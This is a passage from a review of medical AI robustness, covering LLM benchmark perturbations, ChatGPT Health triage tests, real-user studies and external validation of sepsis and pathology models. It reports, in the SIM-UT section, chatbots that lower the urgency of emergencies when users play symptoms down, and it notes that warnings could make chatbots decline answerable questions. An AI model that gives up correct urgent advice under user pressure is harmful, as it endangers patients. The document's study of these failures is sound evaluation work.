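When *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026, GPT-5 was ten months old and GPT-4o was two years old, so the scores on swapped images may no longer describe the models people use. The models' age matters much less for the findings about the benchmark, because a newer model can exploit the same clues in the same 175 questions.

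### When the right answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the answer options instead of the image. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of the questions.

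| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Three other models | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The researchers argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that reasons should keep its score, while one that matches familiar patterns should score lower. But the altered questions are also harder, because recognizing a familiar answer is no longer enough and the test-taker has to reject every other option before choosing "none". This is difficult when an exam asks for the best next step, since the options often include a second-best step that looks acceptable. The study did not test doctors, who might also lose points on the altered questions.

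The differences between models are more informative because every model was given the same 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1 and one of the three other models scored the same on the original questions, but DeepSeek-R1 lost 6 correct answers and the other model lost 23. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the two smallest drops. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

People rarely give a chatbot a list of lettered options, but their questions can also offer only wrong answers. For example, a parent might ask whether a child's rash is measles or rubella when it is neither.

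OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, still did worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested it on MetaMedQA, which includes some questions with no right option and some that nobody can answer, such as questions about a fictional organ. The model was right on 94.6% of the questions with an ordinary answer, 73.9% of those where "None of the above" was correct, and only 8.6% (14 of 162) of those where the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer".

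The researchers had not told GPT-6 Sol that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier work by Griot and colleagues, GPT-4o recognized 3.7% of the unanswerable questions without a warning, but between 44% and 52% when its instructions mentioned the possibility. Warning GPT-4o therefore made far more difference than switching to GPT-6 Sol without a warning. A developer could add such a warning to a medical chatbot, but would have to check that the chatbot did not then decline questions it could answer.

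### The same patient described in another tone

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and physicians respond when patients describe the same symptoms differently. The researchers collected 1,954 cases, including patients' Reddit posts and summaries of cancer patients. They used GPT-4o to produce up to four new versions of each case. One swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one used a more colorful and emotional tone, and one sounded more uncertain or anxious. Before making the gender versions, they excluded cases in which gender could matter medically.

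This produced 6,232 descriptions. For each, five models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, and needed a test or referral. Ten physicians made 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the descriptions. The correct answer for each case was the majority view of three physicians who read the original version.

GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, and individual physicians were right 90.5% of the time. The colorful tone lowered accuracy by 10.1 points for GPT-4o and 15.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B. MedGemma-27B never lost more than 3.6 points, but it had the lowest accuracy on the originals. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting the descriptions often made this worse. A clinic that used such a model might therefore see more patients who did not need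 to come.

Some of the rewriting might have altered the medical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for the original and the rewritten version. The table shows the average change in accuracy across all four kinds of rewriting.

| | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
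| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' figure is nearly circular because the researchers kept only cases where the physicians' majority answer did not change. In every remaining case, at least two of the three physicians who read the new version therefore gave the "correct" answer. The models' losses are better evidence, because physicians who saw only the new wording gave the same advice as those who saw the original, which suggests that the wording still supported that advice. The comparison with physicians should rest on the full set of cases, where Gourabathina and colleagues also found the models more sensitive.

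Two features of the design affect the comparison in opposite directions. Each physician's vote counted toward the majority that defined the right answer, which raises the physicians' score on the original cases. If three physicians answered at random, each would still agree with the majority 75% of the time. No physician read two versions of the same case, so a difference between versions can reflect a difference between physicians, which makes physicians look less consistent than they are.

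Physicians' judgments are a sensible standard for a hospital that wants a chatbot to give the advice its own doctors would give, but a weaker one for deciding what is best for patients. Doctors may share a habit of discounting emotional descriptions, and if that habit were a mistake, a model that correctly responded to a patient's distress would score lower. Only data on patients' later health could show whether the habit is a mistake.

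GPT-4o was more than two years old when the study appeared in September 2026, and the other models dated from 2024 and 2025. High accuracy on the original descriptions did not guarantee stable advice from these models, but the study did not measure how large the effect is in current chatbots. GPT-4o also wrote the reworded descriptions, and real patients may express alarm or doubt quite differently.

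### False claims and everyday words

Patients also bring false beliefs to chatbots. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) compared the effects of false claims and plain language. They used 100 questions about biomedical research, 100 exam questions, and 100 tweets that the model had to classify by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines. In one version they added a false health claim and a note that the evidence did not support it, and in the other they replaced medical terms with everyday ones.

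The false claims lowered the accuracy of four small models by an average of 7.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for everyday words. The drop from false claims ranged from 2.4 points for Llama 3.1-8B to 12.4 for Mistral-7B. In the paper's table, the confidence intervals with and without the claims overlap for every model except Mistral-7B, although Zhao and Yang write that the intervals do not overlap.

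The drop in accuracy also understates how many answers changed. The false claims changed about 20% of the answers from both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano, but accuracy fell by only 6 and 8 points, respectively, because some answers went from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. Any such change would confuse a patient who asked both with and without the false claim.

The small effect of everyday words may not hold for real patients. Zhao and Yang replaced individual terms from a fixed vocabulary and left any accompanying evidence passage in medical language. Patients who don't know the medical term for a symptom may also describe it vaguely or leave it out. Even rewording the names of two blood tests in one exam question led two of the four models to switch to a wrong answer.

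### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known test of a health chatbot, which combined several of these variations. The researchers began testing ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI launched it on January 7, 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 descriptions of patients, and the researchers submitted each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

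The study became known for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. This percentage comes from only 64 of the study's 960 responses, based on four descriptions of either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies.

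| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta | 128 | 0 |

If all six emergencies count, the rate is 33 out of 192, or 17%, so the percentage depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. One of the study's reviewers also pointed out that if the variations hardly affected the model's output, it had not really faced 960 separate tests. The real number of cases behind the 52% figure is closer to four than to 64.

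Remarks by family or friends mattered mainly where the right level of care was debatable. In cases where clinicians accepted either of two adjacent levels, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. In urgent and emergency cases with a single right answer, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Race and gender had no significant effect in either group.

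A less publicized result shows a clearer failure of robustness. The researchers also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner offering crisis support to patients with suicidal thoughts. For one patient description without laboratory results or vital signs, the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none of the 16 when such data were added. For another description, adding the data raised the count from 7 of 16 to all 16. The need for crisis support was the same in both versions of each description, so the added data should not have affected whether the banner appeared.

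OpenAI disputed the study's relevance. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that its design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said it built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Reviewers had also objected that patients do not write like clinicians and that the test forced the model to pick a letter. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their descriptions were complete and well organized, so the model was unlikely to perform better with real patients.

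In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format mattered by giving the 60 descriptions to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the medical facts the same in every format. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, same four emergency cases |
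|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the first format and the third. When the models answered patient-style messages in free text, every answer counted as under-triage was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, a typical reply was to check blood sugar immediately, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high. Two language models scored the replies and had to reduce such advice to one letter. Because the researchers collected a new response for each format, they could not fully separate changes in the advice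 from changes in its scoring.

Requiring models to answer by picking a letter can also make them look worse. In an earlier experiment with the researchers' own description of an asthma attack, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it answered freely. The researchers first argued from this result that more natural questions improve the models' performance, but they withdrew the general claim after the larger experiment showed the opposite.

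Neither the 52% nor the replication's 17% is therefore an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in emergencies. Part of the dispute is about which answer is correct. The physician who audited the replication did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. The tests still show that advice about the same patient can change with the form of the question, and a claim that triage is robust would have to account for this.

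### Longer conversations

In its reply, OpenAI assumes that advice improves when a patient can answer follow-up questions. That is plausible, since 60% of the free-text answers in the replication depended on facts the model did not have. But a longer conversation also gives people more chances to lead a chatbot to change correct advice.

*SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma in more than 5,000 turns of conversation with simulated users. The chatbots at first recognized emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. When the user then played the symptoms down, chatbots built on all three models tended to lower the urgency and end the conversation without further action. A chatbot might keep its assessment after one such remark but change it after the next.

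Some of these users arguably do add new clinical information, although *SIM-UT* describes them as adding none. A doctor would consider a report that the bleeding has almost stopped or that there is no pain. Bleeding in pregnancy can still need urgent assessment after it stops, so the chatbot may well be wrong to back down, but that is a medical judgment about each case. Remarks about cost, distance or a wasted trip to the hospital are a cleaner test because they contain no information about the illness, so the advice should stay the same.

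Incomplete information can be tested in a similar way. *CARE-Bench* (2026) evaluates triage as a patient discloses symptoms in stages. This is closer to how people talk than a single complete description, and it can show whether a chatbot reassures someone before it has enough information.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Studies of real users provide the strongest evidence about how people affect a chatbot's performance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and asked them to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios written by doctors. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Participants then chose one of five levels of care, from staying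 at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly. This makes it possible to see where correct information was lost.

| At least one relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
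| By the participant, after the conversation | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The first loss probably occurred because participants did not tell the model everything in the scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the useful answers the model could give.

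The second loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. Only about a third of these were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. People who used a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than those who used their normal methods, and no better at choosing the level of care.

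Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. One pair of messages is not enough to tell whether the small difference in wording caused the different advice, because a chatbot's answers can vary even when the question is identical, as the worst-of-k scores illustrate.

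In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the modifier here is the person using the system. A test that supplies the complete scenario covers none of the variation between users, so even an excellent score cannot support a claim that the chatbot is robust to it. Exam results also predicted participants' performance poorly. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while participants who used it scored below 20% on the scenario.

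Simulated users were only slightly more informative. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their scores on each scenario did not predict which conditions real people would miss. These results make *SIM-UT* a less reliable guide to how often chatbots back down with real patients, although it can still show that they sometimes do.

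The participants were not ill, and fear might make people who are ill describe their symptoms either more or less carefully. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and OpenAI reports that its more recent models are better at asking for missing context. This could reduce how much information is lost when users leave out details, but better questions would not by themselves help people choose among the conditions the chatbot suggests.

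### Has sensitivity fallen as accuracy has risen?

Whether newer models are more robust depends partly on how sensitivity is measured. Comparing drops in accuracy can make an old, weak model look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. On a test where guessing gives 20%, a model that scores 30% can fall only about 10 points before it reaches chance, while one that scores 90% can fall 70. Models have improved when judged instead by the accuracy they keep when questions are altered. In the test by Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, o3-mini scored about as well on the altered questions as Llama-3.3-70B did on the originals.

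Some newer models also have smaller drops, which their higher accuracy only partly explains. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tested small OpenAI models on questions with no valid option.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Recognized that no option was valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% |

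GPT-5-nano was slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1-mini on ordinary questions but much better at recognizing when no answer option was valid, so the two abilities can improve separately.

GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was still about 21 points lower when "None of the above" was correct, although those questions being harder may explain some of the gap. Without a warning, it was little better than GPT-4o at indicating that a question had no answer. The triage replication also found that models from 2026 remained sensitive to format in emergencies, even though their overall accuracy barely changed.

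Developers and hospitals should therefore not assume that a model with a higher exam score will handle unusual or misleading input better. None of these studies gave the same reworded patient descriptions to models from both 2024 and late 2026, which would be the most direct way to measure progress. Running current models on Gourabathina and colleagues' benchmark would be an easy first step, because it already includes physicians' answers for 2,454 descriptions.

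## Tests on data from other hospitals and later dates

External validation tests a finished model on patients from a place or source that supplied none of its development data. Blurring an X-ray or rewording a question tests one change chosen in advance, but another hospital differs in its patients, machines, record-keeping and habits all at once, often in ways that nobody has listed. External validation can show whether performance carries over to the new setting, but it rarely shows why it does or doesn't.

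### Another site, a later period, one hospital left out

In the simplest design, hospital A freezes its pneumonia tool and hospital B runs it on its own stored X-rays with known diagnoses. This test is more demanding when the hospitals differ more. Two hospitals in one health system may share software, suppliers and even doctors.

A temporal test uses later patients from the same hospitals. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025), for example, built models on children's records from January 2016 to February 2020 and tested them on records from 2021 and 2022. These records leave out most of the pandemic's first year, so the models weren't tested on the initial disruption. Temporal tests take few resources and can catch the effects of new equipment, codes and treatments. However, they miss a model's reliance on hospital features that don't change over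 time. For example, if a model relies on the metal token in the corner of a hospital's X-rays, the test will probably miss this because later X-rays are likely to include the same token.

Developers with data from several hospitals can also leave out one hospital at a time. With five hospitals, they train five models, each on data from four hospitals, and test each model on the hospital left out. Suppose the sensitivities are 91%, 90%, 89%, 88% and 72%. The average is 86%, but a sixth hospital might resemble the one with 72%. This design tests the training method. The model that goes on sale has usually been trained on data from all five hospitals, so nobody has tested it at a new one. Because of underspecification, it may behave differently from the five models that were tested.

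### What to settle before the test

The model has to stay fixed during these tests. If hospital B first retrains the tool on its own patients, the result measures how well the tool works after local training. Hospital B may want to know that, but it is not evidence that the original tool works there.

The threshold also has to stay fixed if the claim is about sensitivity. If hospital B uses its own results to pick the threshold that gives 90% sensitivity, sensitivity cannot fall, and any loss of performance will appear as extra false alarms. Researchers often do this on purpose to compare false alarms at equal sensitivity, but a hospital that installs the tool with the factory setting will not get the same result.

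The definition of the outcome is easier to overlook. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in 2024 and evaluated it against three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

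If a developer quoted the first figure and a hospital measured the third, the AUROC would seem to drop by 0.09, although the patients and the model were the same. Testers also need to decide in advance which predictions count, because a correct warning can be useless if it arrives after the doctor has started treatment.

### Real losses, case mix and chance

Suppose hospital B tests the pneumonia tool on 200 patients with pneumonia, and sensitivity is 75% instead of 90%. Half of hospital B's patients have faint shadows on the lung, compared with a fifth of hospital A's, and faint shadows are harder to detect. Applying hospital A's detection rates to hospital B's mix of patients shows how much of the drop in sensitivity this difference explains.

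| | Dense shadows | Faint shadows | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at hospital A | 152 of 160 (95%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Expected at hospital B from its mix alone | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 165 of 200 (82.5%) |
| Found at hospital B | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 150 of 200 (75%) |

The mix of patients accounts for 7.5 of the 15 points. The other 7.5 points were lost among patients of the same kind, perhaps because of the scanner. At this sample size, the 15-point drop is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so it is almost certainly real. The 7.5 points not explained by patient mix are uncertain by about 9 points, so they could be due to chance.

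The tool misses a quarter of the pneumonias at hospital B. If the claim was a sensitivity of at least 80%, the tool has failed, even if case mix explains some of the loss. The calculation is still useful because it suggests what to do next. A new scanner setting might recover the second half of the loss, but not the first. The method can only adjust for recorded differences.

Case mix also affects the AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, more than two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.92 among those patients, very few of whom had sepsis, and 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall AUROC of 0.89 therefore depends heavily on how many visits without admission are in the data, and a hospital that tested the model only on inpatients could get a much lower figure even if nothing were wrong with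 the model.

Many tests are so small that chance alone can make a model seem to fail. *Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model from Nanjing that predicts liver injury in children with pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*. Its AUROC was 0.829 on held-out patients at the first hospital and 0.755 on 640 patients at a second. Only 55 of the 1,321 children in the study had liver injury. If liver injury was equally common at both hospitals, the second had about 27 cases, and the true AUROC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.86. That range includes 0.829, so "fails" is too strong. Narrowing the uncertainty to 0.05 either way would take about 130 cases, or roughly 3,000 children.

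### How much models lose

Reviews that pool many tests are less affected by chance. Yesil's *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (2026) summarizes one such review, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, of models that predict which patients will become dangerously cold during surgery. The review combined 28 studies with 60,796 patients. The average C-index, which is the same as the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.84 on training data, 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation.

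Yesil attributes the drop to overfitting, but differences between hospitals are a more likely explanation. A model that had overfitted its training patients should also do worse on other patients from the same hospital, yet the first two figures are identical. The external figure covers only the models that were tested externally, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. Its plausible range, 0.71 to 0.82, just overlaps with the internal one, 0.81 to 0.88. Many of the models used information from during the operation, such as its total length, which isn't known when a warning would be most useful.

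Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, reviewed external tests of the prediction tools that Epic builds into its records software. They found 22 studies, covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

| Epic tool | Average external AUROC |
|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 |
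| End-of-life care | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 |
| Sepsis | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 |

The averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures, and for three of the tools (sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care) they fell below the range of uncertainty Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies were of its first-generation models.

Many models never get such a test. Most of the hypothermia models were built from a single hospital's past records, and Xian and colleagues found in their survey that developers had tested only about a tenth of biomedical foundation models on data from external sites. If developers who expect a poor result are less likely to run the test, the published averages may overstate how well models perform.

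Some models perform nearly as well at a new hospital. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that estimates the risk of delirium, a sudden state of confusion. Its AUROC was 0.94 at Mount Sinai Hospital and 0.91 at Mount Sinai Morningside, which ran it live without retraining it. This is probably the model that Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*. The patients at Morningside were older and differed in their diagnoses and in how many had dementia. Positive predictive value was higher there, at 25.9% compared with 19.4%, most likely because delirium was more common, since the model separated patients slightly less well. However, the two hospitals belong to one health system, and the model relies partly on the wording of clinical notes, which could vary more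 elsewhere.

### The Epic Sepsis Model, first version

Epic's sepsis score illustrates the difficulties of external testing. Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record, including whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

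*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong and others, University of Michigan, 2021) reports an independent test on 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the hospitalizations with an alert involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

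Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag many patients, and that doctors and nurses should use a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but could only have increased missed cases. The objection does not apply to the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

The definition of sepsis matters more. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a different question, since a model built this way learns to predict "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians" (quoted in Malcom, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The drop from about 0.80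 to 0.63 therefore reflects a new hospital, later patients and a different definition of sepsis, and these figures do not show how much of it the move to Michigan caused. The 0.63 figure was still more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to rely on the alerts.

### Did the alerts come before doctors had acted?

A model whose inputs include antibiotic orders can score well because those orders show that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this contributed. They evaluated the same scores three times, with different cutoffs, on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

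| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment came before the patient formally met the criteria. Evaluators often count only the scores from before the patient meets the criteria, but this still gives the model credit for cases that doctors had already noticed. With the strictest cutoff, 5% of alerts were correct, about the same as if the hospital had picked patients at random.

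The 0.47 suggests that the first version gave doctors little information about sepsis beyond what they already suspected. It does not mean that higher scores indicated lower risk. Kamran and colleagues used each hospitalization's highest score before the cutoff, and patients whose doctors acted early had less time to reach a high score.

In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier external tests had found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest matches the result of Kamran and colleagues' strictest test, so part of the range reflects differences in how researchers tested the model rather than differences between hospitals.

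### The second version

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They used the Sepsis-3 definition at every site and set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
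| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median length of stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version ran silently on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Comparing the two versions this way gives the fairest evidence of progress, because the hospitals, dates and definition were the same for both. Comparing 0.92 with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the earlier study covered only admitted patients and the later one included many short emergency visits.

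The new version also depends less on doctors having acted first. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not drop when they counted only scores from before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. So the score still does better once a doctor is suspicious enough to order a lactate test.

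All four health systems had trained the model on their own past patients, so the study does not test whether one fixed model works in four places. Differences between sites were still large. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that begins before a patient reaches the hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay. Short visits at Emory and MetroHealth may also have raised the AUROC there, as emergency visits did at Mass General Brigham.

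The last row of the table concerns which sepsis cases were counted. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan these were 30% of all cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the sepsis there, not 60%. The definition of sepsis also includes only patients who eventually received a culture and antibiotics, so it omits cases that doctors never treated.

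False alarms remain the main practical problem. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Pathology slides from five hospitals

Pathologists stain tissue to examine it under a microscope, and the color of the stain varies between laboratories. Camelyon17 is a standard test of whether a model can cope with this variation. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, cuts 50 lymph node slides from five hospitals into small square patches. The model must decide whether the center of each patch contains tumor. Developers train the model on slides from three hospitals and test it on slides from the other two.

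*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a standard network in this way. Its accuracy was 96.6% on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the other two. Half of the patches in each set contain tumor, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. Data from the other two hospitals was not used to choose the model.

The drop is large, but the 96.6% comes from a relatively easy test. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that the held-out patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The model might score lower on new patients, even at the training hospitals. The 67.3% is also uncertain, because its 85,054 patches come from just ten slides. If each slide supplied an equal number, a single badly stained one could move the result by as much as 10 points. Prevalence cannot explain the difference, since half the patches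 in every set show tumor.

Pathology foundation models are trained on far more slides, but their output can still reveal which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them. A foundation model turns each image into a long list of numbers, and images with similar lists are called neighbors. The study's "Robustness Index" compares how strongly neighbors share biology, such as the type of cancer, with how strongly they share a hospital. A value above 1 means that biology dominates. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, exceeded 1, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), and for nine of them a simple classifier could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy.

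A model can encode which hospital an image came from without relying on it, as with the X-ray networks that Zech and colleagues studied. Here the evidence of harm is more direct. When classifiers built on these models got the type of cancer wrong, the errors could be traced to images of other cancers from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later comparison of 20 models, which scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on an index where 1 would be full robustness. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Standardizing the colors and statistically removing differences between hospitals did not eliminate the drops in performance, even when combined.

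*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrained ten models to weaken the hospital's signature. It attributes this signature to differences in surgical technique, laboratory protocols, stains and scanners. Color correction alone could not remove all of these differences.

### How fast models age

Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's AUROC for every week of their study and found no decline, but the study lasted less than six months. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, followed a much longer period. They used records of mental health patients at Mass General Brigham from 2005 on to predict who would attempt suicide within a year. To measure aging, they compared an old model with one trained in the same year as the test:

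aging loss = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5).

The denominator is the new model's AUROC minus 0.50, the AUROC of guessing. If the new model has an AUROC of 0.80 and the old one 0.75, the old model has lost 0.05 out of 0.30, or 17%. Models trained on a single year's patients lost more than 17% after eight years.

The ADAPT method prepares a model for future changes. It first fits a separate risk formula to each past year and to the current one. It then treats mixtures of these formulas as possible futures and discards any that predict poorly for current patients. Finally, it selects the formula whose worst performance across the remaining futures is best. Hospitals need to share only the formulas, not patients' records.

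| Method | AUROC, trained and tested in the same year | Average loss after 2 years | Average loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| One model trained on all years so far | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Maximin also optimizes for the worst case, but it does not exclude possible futures that fit current patients badly. Its AUROC fell the least over eight years but was the lowest at the start. A buyer who looked only at the decline would choose the worst model, because a small decline does not show that a model performs well. For the same reason, a model with a steady sensitivity of 60% can pass a stability test.

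These comparisons vary more than the age of the training data. When Xiong and colleagues predicted suicide attempts in 2020, the model trained on all data up to 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888, and the one trained on data up to 2015 had 0.824. The 2015 model was trained on fewer patients as well as older data, and American hospitals had changed their diagnostic codes in between. ADAPT's AUROC stayed between 0.862 and 0.909 for every training year.

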